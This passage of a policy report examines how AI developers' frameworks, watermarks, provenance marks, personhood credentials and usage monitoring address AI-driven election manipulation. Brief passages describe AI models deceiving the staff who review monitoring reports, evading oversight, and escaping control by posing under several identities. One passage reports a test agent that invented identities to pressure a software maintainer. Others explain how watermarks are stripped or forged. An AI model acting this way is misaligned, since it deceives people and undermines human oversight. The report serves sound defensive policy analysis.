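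- severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new, meaning that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria of its Preparedness Framework, but did not specify which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its written rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

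Election manipulation probably fails the severity test, since a stolen election need not kill anyone or destroy any wealth. It is plausibly net new, because no propagandist in 2021 could cheaply hold a separate conversation with each of a million voters. The last criterion is harder to judge, because the damage usually builds slowly and voters can remedy it only if the winner keeps holding real elections. Manipulating one person in a critical position fits the criteria better, since an official persuaded by a model to authorise an attack could cause thousands of deaths at once. However, measurability is a problem for this risk because companies have published no tests of it.

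The 2025 version removed the persuasion category but kept parts of it. The category had included tests of deception and of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. Both reappeared in new "Research Categories", areas that OpenAI would study without yet setting thresholds. One covers models that use deception to undermine their safeguards. Another covers models that carry out long operations such as cyberattacks on their own, using social engineering where needed. The framework therefore still covers the parts of persuasion most relevant to loss of control and cyberattacks, but not the part most relevant to voters.

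Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, feared that companies would give a risk lower priority just as their systems got closer to posing it. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found the decision reasonable because, he argued, manipulation is hard to test for before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

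### How manipulation came back

OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and California's law. The framework lists four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its description of manipulation names influence operations and election interference.

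That entry commits OpenAI to little. For each of the other risks, OpenAI sets three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It sets no tiers for manipulation, so no test result would delay a release. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI also still describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two signs of growing danger, the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability. Neither involved voters, and it is not yet known whether the new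 version will include persuasion.

### Google's threshold

Google has committed to more than OpenAI. Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google kept it in version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google calls the level exploratory, but a model that reached it would need the same safety case and internal approval as one that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The results of DeepMind's manipulation experiments can therefore inform that approval decision, while OpenAI's framework has no equivalent decision for its own experiments to inform.

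Google gives no number for "substantially" and does not say whether a national vote is one of the identified contexts. It has also introduced lower "tracked" levels, for significant but not severe harm, that cover weapons and models that might escape oversight but not manipulation. A model that could disrupt one ordinary election without causing severe harm might therefore not reach any of Google's levels.

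Google recommends the same protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with weapons. It argues against anything stricter on the grounds that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This argument is convincing for a months-long propaganda campaign, but much less so for a deception in the last days before a vote, when officials and journalists have little time to respond and the effect on voters has no time to fade.

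Google's manipulation level covers misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. A separate part of the framework, on misalignment, covers a model that manipulates its own supervisors. The first level in that part concerns whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. So Google, like OpenAI, handles dangers to elections and to oversight separately.

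Anthropic has also set tiers for manipulation, which is some evidence that manipulation is not too vague for thresholds. But its test of influence campaigns is saturated, which shows how hard it is to keep such thresholds useful.

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it is vague about how. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign.

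The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried about an earlier draft that made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary.

The code defines manipulation as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This puts voters and gatekeepers in the same category, which neither OpenAI nor Google clearly does. OpenAI's examples are all campaigns aimed at the public. However, signatories to the code write their own test scenarios, and the code requires only that the number and detail be "appropriate", so a company might test only whether its model can manipulate ordinary voters.

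The code is stricter about thresholds. For each of the four risks, a signatory must run up-to-date tests, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Companies may replace tiers with other criteria only for additional risks they identify themselves. OpenAI's public document has neither tiers nor an estimate for manipulation. That does not prove a breach, because the document is only a summary and signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks. Still, OpenAI says its method for assessing manipulation is in the "early stages", so any tiers in the full version are probably rudimentary. The public may never see them. CSET points out that signatories have to publish summaries only under limited conditions and that they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

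The code also doesn't cover much of today's election manipulation. It applies to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a campaign can clone a politician's voice or write a misleading script with a less advanced model. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic expressed support for the code, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way.

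### Counting deaths and dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a published framework for catastrophic risk and sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for the law uses a similar threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Both thresholds are far below the thousands of casualties and hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's 2025 framework.

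Lowering the threshold for deaths or property damage would do little to cover election manipulation. Suppose a fake video keeps 50,000 people from voting and changes who governs a state. If nobody dies and no property is damaged, the measured harm is zero, whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 5,000. The video could count if it set off deadly riots, but someone would have to trace the deaths back to the model through many other people's decisions. An influence operation of thousands of small posts is also hard to describe as a single incident. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues used a separate scale for harm to democratic norms, which avoids the problem of counting only deaths and property damage.

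The EU code has no such casualty count, and it more likely explains why manipulation is on OpenAI's list. Both documents list the same four categories, and OpenAI's descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks follow the code almost word for word. OpenAI's 2025 criteria, however, require a harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Under the EU code, speed and irreversibility make a systemic risk more serious, but a risk can qualify without either.

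| Source | How it describes serious harm | Place of manipulation | Levels for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm for many people | One of four tracked risks | Four |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Outside the framework | None |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | One of four listed risks | None published |
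| Google, 2026 | Harm "at severe scale" | One of three misuse risks | One, exploratory |
| European Commission, 2025 | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | One of four specified risks | Each signatory must set its own |

### Should manipulation be on the list?

One argument against including election manipulation is that safety frameworks call for a decision based on tests before release, while the damage from an influence operation depends heavily on who later runs it, how many accounts they control, and whether anyone pays attention. The basic income experiment supports this, because one open conversation changed far more minds than eight weeks of hidden persuasion. A company could delay a fairly harmless model if it knew only the open conversation result, or release one that works very well for someone who contacts voters directly if it knew only the hidden persuasion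 result.

A longer list also has drawbacks. In 2025, OpenAI defended its high bar for severe harm as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size, and every added category needs its own experts and tests for each major release. Persuasion is especially awkward to add because the same ability also does good. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold that treated all persuasive power as dangerous would penalise this use too.

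These are good reasons to be careful about letting one persuasion score block a release, but weaker reasons for leaving manipulation out altogether. OpenAI's framework had an intermediate option, its Research Categories, where the company put nuclear weapons partly because it could not study them fully without classified information. It promised to develop better tests for those categories and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. If the problem with persuasion was poor measurement, the same treatment would have suited it. Once OpenAI removed persuasion entirely, its framework no longer required it to find out whether the next model was much more persuasive than the last.

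In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to deal with much of the ordinary persuasion problem. But he argues that no social response could cope with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and that a company has to measure that risk long before it becomes a problem. No experiment has found a model close to that level, but the argument doesn't depend on one, because its point is that developers should notice when models are getting close. It is strongest where the harm would be permanent, for example if a government used a persuasive model to win the power to end fair elections. A company that relied on monitoring might then discover the problem only after the people able to correct it had lost office.

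Monitoring can catch a customer who uses a company's model to deceive voters, but it offers much less protection if the model deceives the employees who read the monitoring reports, and none before monitoring begins. The case for testing models before wide use, including use inside the company, is therefore strong when the risk is deception of gatekeepers. For elections, companies can reasonably rely more on monitoring, provided that they also measure persuasion at each major release and publish the results. The EU code's wording allows both approaches. Its signatories would need to write separate scenarios and tiers for voters and gatekeepers, and the AI Office would have to reject a framework that covered only one of these targets.

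## Can provenance marks protect voters, and do they help against catastrophe?

Safety frameworks and monitoring apply inside the company that runs a model. Once a fake video is circulating, viewers and platforms have to judge it for themselves, and people are bad at spotting fakes by eye. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports a Utah Valley University study in which people found deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations, at least as credible as real videos. Provenance marks could make content easier to judge by showing where it came from and how someone made or edited it. In elections, they work best when the people making the content have little to hide. Their most promising use against catastrophe is a narrow one, confirming official statements during a military crisis.

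### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the coalition that wrote it, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera, editing program or AI generator records facts about a file, such as when it was made and with what tool. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a known company or organisation. A viewer's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature. If the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, the file has not changed since it was signed. An editing program that follows the standard adds a new signed record, so the file carries its history.

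The simplest way to defeat the system is to remove the record. A screenshot doesn't contain it, and many platforms delete metadata from uploaded files. Schaul (2025) tested this for the Washington Post in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, using an AI-made video that carried C2PA data. Only YouTube told users the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look.

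A valid signature also proves only who signed the file, and the signer may be careless. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got one to sign an image it had not taken. The faked Biden calls in New Hampshire exposed a similar weakness in the signatures that US phone companies use to verify caller numbers. The Federal Communications Commission found that one company, Lingo Telecom, had given those calls the highest level of verification although the number was false.

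### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID watermarks images with two neural networks. One changes the pixels in ways people can't see, and the other is trained to recognise those changes even after someone crops or compresses the picture.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the signal has to lie in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set out a simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours words from one half, the "list", whenever several words would do. A person who doesn't know the list will use words from it about half the time. The detector counts the listed words and calculates a z-score, which measures how far the count is from chance:

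z = (words found on the list − n/2) ÷ √(n/4), where n is the number of words.

In a 200-word text, about 100 words would be on the list by chance, with a typical variation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector finds 140, the z-score is 40 ÷ 7.1, or about 5.7. Roughly one in 100 million human texts would score that high by chance. If someone then rewords the text and 115 listed words remain, the z-score falls to about 2.1, which about 2% of human texts would reach by chance. A platform that flagged every text with that score or higher would wrongly accuse about 200 of every 10,000 human authors.

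| Text | Expected on the list | Found | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 100 | 140 | 5.7 |
| 200 words, reworded | 100 | 115 | 2.1 |
| One 30-word post, unedited | 15 | 21 | 2.2 |
| Twenty such posts together | 300 | 420 | 9.8 |
| 2,000 words, reworded as heavily | 1,000 | 1,150 | 6.7 |

Text watermarks are much easier to detect in longer text. An influence operation usually writes short posts, and a single post is too short to identify even if nobody has edited it. But an investigator who already suspects that 20 posts come from one network can test them together and get a very clear result. Text watermarks are therefore more useful for investigating a suspected network than for labelling each post as it appears. The investigator would need the developer's help, because the detection key has to stay secret. Anyone who had it could check whether they had erased the watermark.

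The rewording takes less work than one might expect from the count. In the 2023 method, the list for each word depends on the word before it, so replacing one word disturbs the evidence from both that word and the next. Someone who replaced about 78 of the 200 words at random would bring the count down from 140 to about 115, and another language model could do that in seconds. Google uses a more elaborate method in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini replies, and users rated them about equally. That is good evidence that a company can mark its text without making it noticeably worse for users, but heavy rewording still weakens the signal.

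Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can resist every attacker. An attacker who can make small random changes, and can tell which ones preserve quality, can eventually remove any mark. People who run an open-weight model can often switch the watermark off. Attackers can also forge marks. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) used less than $50 in queries to learn several text watermarks well enough to imitate them more than 80% of the time. A campaign could use a forged mark to make a rival's genuine statement look AI-made.

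### Detectors that need no mark

Other detectors look for traces that AI generators leave by accident, such as odd lighting, unnatural pauses or predictable wording. This is the only one of these techniques that could catch an attacker who uses an unmarked model, because it needs no cooperation from the model's developer. But the detectors learn from past fakes, and new generators leave different traces. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated on social media. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older test sets.

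False alarms are a particular problem where most content is genuine. A text detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 and withdrew that July caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If 1,000 of 10,000 political posts were AI-written, it would have flagged 260 of those and 810 written by people. Newer tools are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages. Short posts remain harder, for the same reason that they are hard to watermark.

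### What marks would have exposed in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 offer a test of these techniques. In September, The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reported on 16 videos in which celebrities, under a CNN logo, seemed to call Democrats criminals and urge people not to vote for them. Antibot4Navalny, also known as Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed the videos to Russia and linked them to a bot network called Matryoshka. The headline of Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) credits US intelligence with the attribution, but the article doesn't support this. It cites two Democratic lawmakers, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, who had read a classified report on Russia's use of AI for disinformation in general.

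*Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the network made the clips by taking real footage of the celebrities, altering the audio and adding the logo. AI watermarking would not have flagged the footage, because it was real. A watermark in the audio might have worked if the network had used a commercial voice tool, but a state-backed operation can easily choose a tool that doesn't add watermarks. CNN could sign its own videos, but a missing signature would alert only viewers who expected one, and most genuine news clips on social media don't have one either.

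On October 20, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. Meduza reports that researchers from Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University traced it to another Russian operation, Storm-1516. One post drew more than 1.3 million views, but Bloomberg found that Russian bots inflate view counts, so the figure is weak evidence of reach. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, could call the video only "likely AI-generated" in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. A watermark from a known generator would have confirmed that the video was made with AI.

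Google's and Microsoft's AI tools went on to repeat the video's false claims. Marks could help here even if voters never notice them, because a search engine or chatbot could check every video for a watermark and refuse to treat a marked one as evidence. This check would still miss unmarked fakes and deceptions that don't need AI. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos that attached real people's names and photographs to false stories about two Democratic Senate candidates, and a genuine photograph would pass any test for AI.

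Most of the AI-made material that researchers have counted came from American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for AI-made ads by searching for AI disclaimers, following news reports and having staff check for signs of AI. It published its counts in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* in May and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) in September. The October figures come from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

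| Count | AI-made advertisements | Spending | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| To October 11, 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave $187 million as the final total and reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. In 2024 the project had found less than $50,000. Both sums are small compared with the more than $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on all advertising, a figure from *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

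The project calls its totals an undercount, because it can't spot every use of AI. The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than 70%, because AI use is harder to identify in advertisements that don't disclose it. Watermarks could help most with campaign advertisements. Campaigns that buy television time work openly and probably use ordinary commercial tools, so a broadcaster could check each file for a watermark before airing it.

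A mark would show only that these advertisements used AI, though, not which of them deceive people. Rogelberg notes that some campaigns use AI only to replace stock footage such as a handshake. At the other extreme, the campaign of Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-made Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis, and a notice about AI appeared only after 20 seconds. According to Dale Leal, the advertisement was based on Talarico's real remarks. Republicans' Senate campaign committee released another, 85-second imitation of him. CNN's Dale quotes an expert who called it "hyper-realistic", and critics in IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* found its "AI GENERATED" label easy to miss.

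Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. The deepfakes therefore didn't defeat him, but nobody knows whether he would have won more votes without them.

### Do labels change what people believe?

A mark helps voters only if someone tells them about it and they respond sensibly. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people less likely to believe or share a headline, but its effect was only a third as large as that of a "false" label. It reduced trust in true headlines as much as in false ones. If most AI-made content is harmless, a universal label would make honest users somewhat less credible while only slightly weakening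 dishonest ones.

Labels seem even less effective against arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some people that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much their opinions changed.

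Even a video that people know is fake can influence them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. A specific warning reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Some participants who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when judging the person's guilt. The notice in the Paxton advertisement appeared 20 seconds in, which is weaker than a warning beforehand, so it probably undid little of the impression the video had made.

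Labelling only some fakes may also make the unlabelled ones more convincing. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people believed unmarked false headlines slightly more, apparently because they assumed someone had checked the rest. The experiment tested fact-checkers' warnings, but people could easily reason the same way about AI labels. If voters learn that fakes carry a mark, a Russian video without one may look more genuine than it would if no marks existed.

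Fear of fakes can also help politicians escape blame for things they really did. The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-made. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested on more than 15,000 Americans whether politicians gain from calling true stories fake. Politicians who dismissed a written report of a scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who didn't respond, but the tactic didn't work against video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when convincing AI video was rare, so politicians may find it easier to dismiss real video now. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to conclude "I'm not going to believe anything". In Axios' *Welcome to the AI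 election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nate Persily says people were already losing faith in the institutions that tell them what is true, and he thinks AI is making this worse.

Signed metadata could counter the liar's dividend, since a photographer whose camera signs pictures has evidence that they are real. But many important recordings come from bystanders or whistleblowers with ordinary phones, who may also need to stay anonymous. The more the public expects a signature, the more easily a politician can dismiss a genuine recording without one.

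### Disclosure laws and the courts

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts duties on both the companies that make AI generators and the people who publish the content. Providers of AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a way machines can detect, as far as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter duties for satire and art. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Article 50 took effect in August 2026, but lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market a few extra months to add the marks. A draft code of practice for Article 50 found that no single technique was enough and called for companies to combine metadata with watermarks.

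California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. Large platforms must begin showing users provenance data in 2027, which addresses the weakness the Washington Post found. The law does not cover text, so it would do nothing about AI-written posts.

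A patchwork of narrower state laws also covers political deepfakes. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections by the 2024 vote, according to PolitiFact. By June 2026 the number was above 30, and most of these laws require disclaimers, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Many have large gaps. Common Dreams notes that the Texas law covers only state races in the last 30 days before a vote, so it did not apply to an advertisement about Talarico, who was running for federal office. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a California rule that depends on whether the maker intended to harm a candidate or deceive voters. Ridout and Franz, two of the Wesleyan project's directors, blame this patchwork for the many advertisements without disclosures in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political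 ads* (2026). The Washington Times reported in May 2026 that a federal bill against deceptive AI in elections had seen no action since it was referred to committees in 2025.

The First Amendment limits how far states can close these gaps. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls published a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed one law against deceptive AI content about elections and another that required large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls sued in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and the social network X and others joined the challenge. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, objecting that it restricted speech based on its subject and was much broader than necessary. The label the law required for parody would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck down that law under the First Amendment. He also ruled against the platform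 law, because federal law already shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Courts have reached different results. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's deepfake law in January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. In Minnesota, a judge refused a request from Kohls and a state lawmaker to suspend a similar law in January 2025. She found that the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that the lawmaker had waited too long to sue. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere, so other states can keep enforcing comparable laws until someone challenges them successfully.

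A law requiring hidden marks may be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on deceptive election videos, because it applies to every image a generator makes and no official has to decide which political speech is deceptive. It would also be easier to enforce, since regulators can inspect a few dozen large companies but not everyone who posts a video. These laws would not, however, make a foreign intelligence service mark its fakes.

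### Confirming messages in a military crisis

Provenance marks would most clearly help against catastrophe when a government has minutes to decide whether a hostile statement or an order to surrender is real. In March 2022, hackers put a deepfake on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his troops to lay down their arms. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. A fake during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was more worrying because both countries have nuclear weapons. In it, a Pakistani general appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets repeated the claim.

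Armed forces already authenticate orders. An American president who ordered a nuclear strike would have to identify himself with a secret code, so a convincing imitation of his voice would not be enough. Provenance marks on public video add nothing to that system, but they could help leaders, journalists and foreign governments check the statements they see outside it. If Pakistan's army signed every official video, an Indian newsroom could check a general's statement within seconds and treat an unsigned version with suspicion.

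Signatures suit this task better than they suit ordinary political content. There are few official sources, and the people checking are professionals who can learn to expect a signature every time, so a missing one is grounds for suspicion. An election office could use the same method to confirm polling hours and results. Both uses would share the technical standard and checking software, but each institution would have to protect its own keys. The main danger is a stolen key, which would make a fake order or result more convincing than an unsigned one.

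So far this use is mostly a proposal. The US National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Canada and Britain recommended signed metadata for sensitive media in January 2025, and the BBC has tried it on news footage. No one has measured whether signed metadata would change decisions in a real crisis, and a leader under attack might act before anyone has checked it.

### Marking biological designs

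AI models can now design proteins and DNA, and some researchers want those designs to carry a watermark. *FoldMark* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) hides a signal in the structures that protein-design models produce, which can identify the user who requested a design. If a dangerous protein appeared, investigators might be able to trace it to that user's account. Researchers have tested the method in experiments, but DNA manufacturers do not require such marks.

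The mark would give little protection against a determined attacker. It shows that AI designed a sequence, but harmless medicines designed by AI would carry it too, and a copy of a natural virus would not. An attacker could also use a model without a watermark. A DNA manufacturer therefore has to check what a sequence might do, whether or not it has a mark. Biological watermarks are more likely to help investigators after an accident or careless misuse. They would do nothing for voters, because the technique shares only its general idea with marking a video.

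### Identifying AI agents and people

An AI agent that acts online could carry an identifier linking it to the company or person responsible. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *IDs for AI Systems*, partly so that people harmed by an agent could find out whom to hold responsible. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already uses a simple version, signing its requests to websites so that a site can recognise it and decide whether to let it in.

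Voluntary identifiers work for agents whose operators follow the rules. In AISI's hacking test, an agent invented several online identities to pressure a software maintainer. Voluntary identifiers would not have exposed it, because it was posing as other people. A Russian bot network has the same reason to avoid identifying itself. A site would have to demand proof from everyone to stop either one.

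*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for people to prove to a website that they are real without revealing their name. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't already received a credential. That person can then use cryptography to show a website that they hold one. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so sites cannot combine their records, but anyone who tries to open a second account on the same site produces the same pseudonym again. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, runs a version based on eye scans and has enrolled millions of people. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, have ordered it to stop collecting scans.

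Of these measures, personhood credentials come closest to addressing a cause shared by both risks. An influence operation depends on posing as many different people. An AI system that had escaped control might do the same to open accounts, rent computers or pressure an overseer under several identities. But nobody has tested credentials against an escaped system or shown that they reduce election manipulation. An attacker could also pay people for their credentials. In a hypothetical case, buying 10,000 credentials at $20 each would cost $200,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a state. An AI system would need only one person willing to help it get past a check.

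Credentials could also make extreme concentration of power more likely. If people needed one to speak online, a government that issued them could create thousands for its supporters and refuse them to its opponents. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so no single issuer decides who counts as a person. But someone who registers with five issuers may be able to open five accounts, which is part of the problem credentials are meant to solve.

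## Can the filters and monitoring that catch weapon-seekers also catch influence operations?

A developer can see what people ask its model to do, so it can often intervene before a website or a voter could. Filters block harmful answers, while investigators monitor usage to find the people behind the requests. Filters work much better against weapon-seekers than against influence operations, because a request for weapon instructions is usually harmful in itself, unlike most requests for political essays. Monitoring can catch both, but investigators have to recognise a propagandist by the pattern of an account's activity, which means looking closely at a lot of ordinary political writing.

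### From refusal to ban

A developer begins with refusal training, rewarding the model during post-training for declining dangerous requests and helping with the rest. The model then refuses on its own, but people can sometimes find wording that gets past the training.

Companies use classifiers, separate models that read the user's request and the main model's answer and can block either one. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers that it had trained mainly on questions about chemical and biological weapons. They cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%, and blocked only an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of what counts as harmful and harmless in the field. A similar list for elections would be much harder to write, because the same paragraph can be honest campaigning or covert propaganda.

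Other layers cover more than a single exchange. Software can score an account's conversations over time and search for signs of coordination, such as dozens of accounts sending nearly identical prompts. Investigators then read some of the conversations and compare them with posts and websites elsewhere. They may ban the account and linked accounts, and pass leads to social media platforms, other AI companies or the police.

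| Layer | Against weapon-seekers | Against influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Withholds an answer that is dangerous in anyone's hands | Stops obvious fakes but few essays or comments |
| Classifiers | Catch many requests that get past the training | Have the same difficulty with ordinary political writing |
| Account review | Can reveal a project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts | Shows intent that no single request reveals |
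| Investigation | May be too slow if the model has already helped | Can uncover a whole network |
| Bans | Cannot take back an answer | Interrupt the work until the operators find another account or model |
| Sharing leads | Can alert police before an attack | Helps platforms remove fake accounts |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign that no filter could sensibly have blocked. People in China, probably working for a private company with provincial governments as clients, asked ChatGPT for English comments complaining that data centres raise household electricity bills. Fake American accounts posted the comments on X next to links to genuine news stories. Many real Americans make the same complaint, so a filter that blocked it would have silenced far more Americans than Chinese operators.

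ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, since such attacks are objectionable whoever asks for them. Other behaviour exposed the operators, who wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location with VPNs, asked for code to automate logins to several platforms, and uploaded work reports on how to keep fake Facebook accounts alive.

Hacking falls somewhere between weapons and propaganda. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to target about 30 organisations. The hackers divided the work into small tasks and claimed to be testing a client's defences, so many of their requests looked like routine security work. Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity, spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and warned the targets. A company that builds this kind of account review to stop dangerous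 cyberattacks can use much of the same software and some of the same staff to look for propagandists.

### How well do models refuse election fakes?

Some election requests, such as one for a forged government memo, are harmful enough in themselves for a filter to catch. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of these requests that the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. The team first posed as election deniers and presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. All six rejected the claims, even when pressed.

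Other tests of text had similar results. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini gave ambiguous or hedged responses to 22% and 18% of them. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the false premise.

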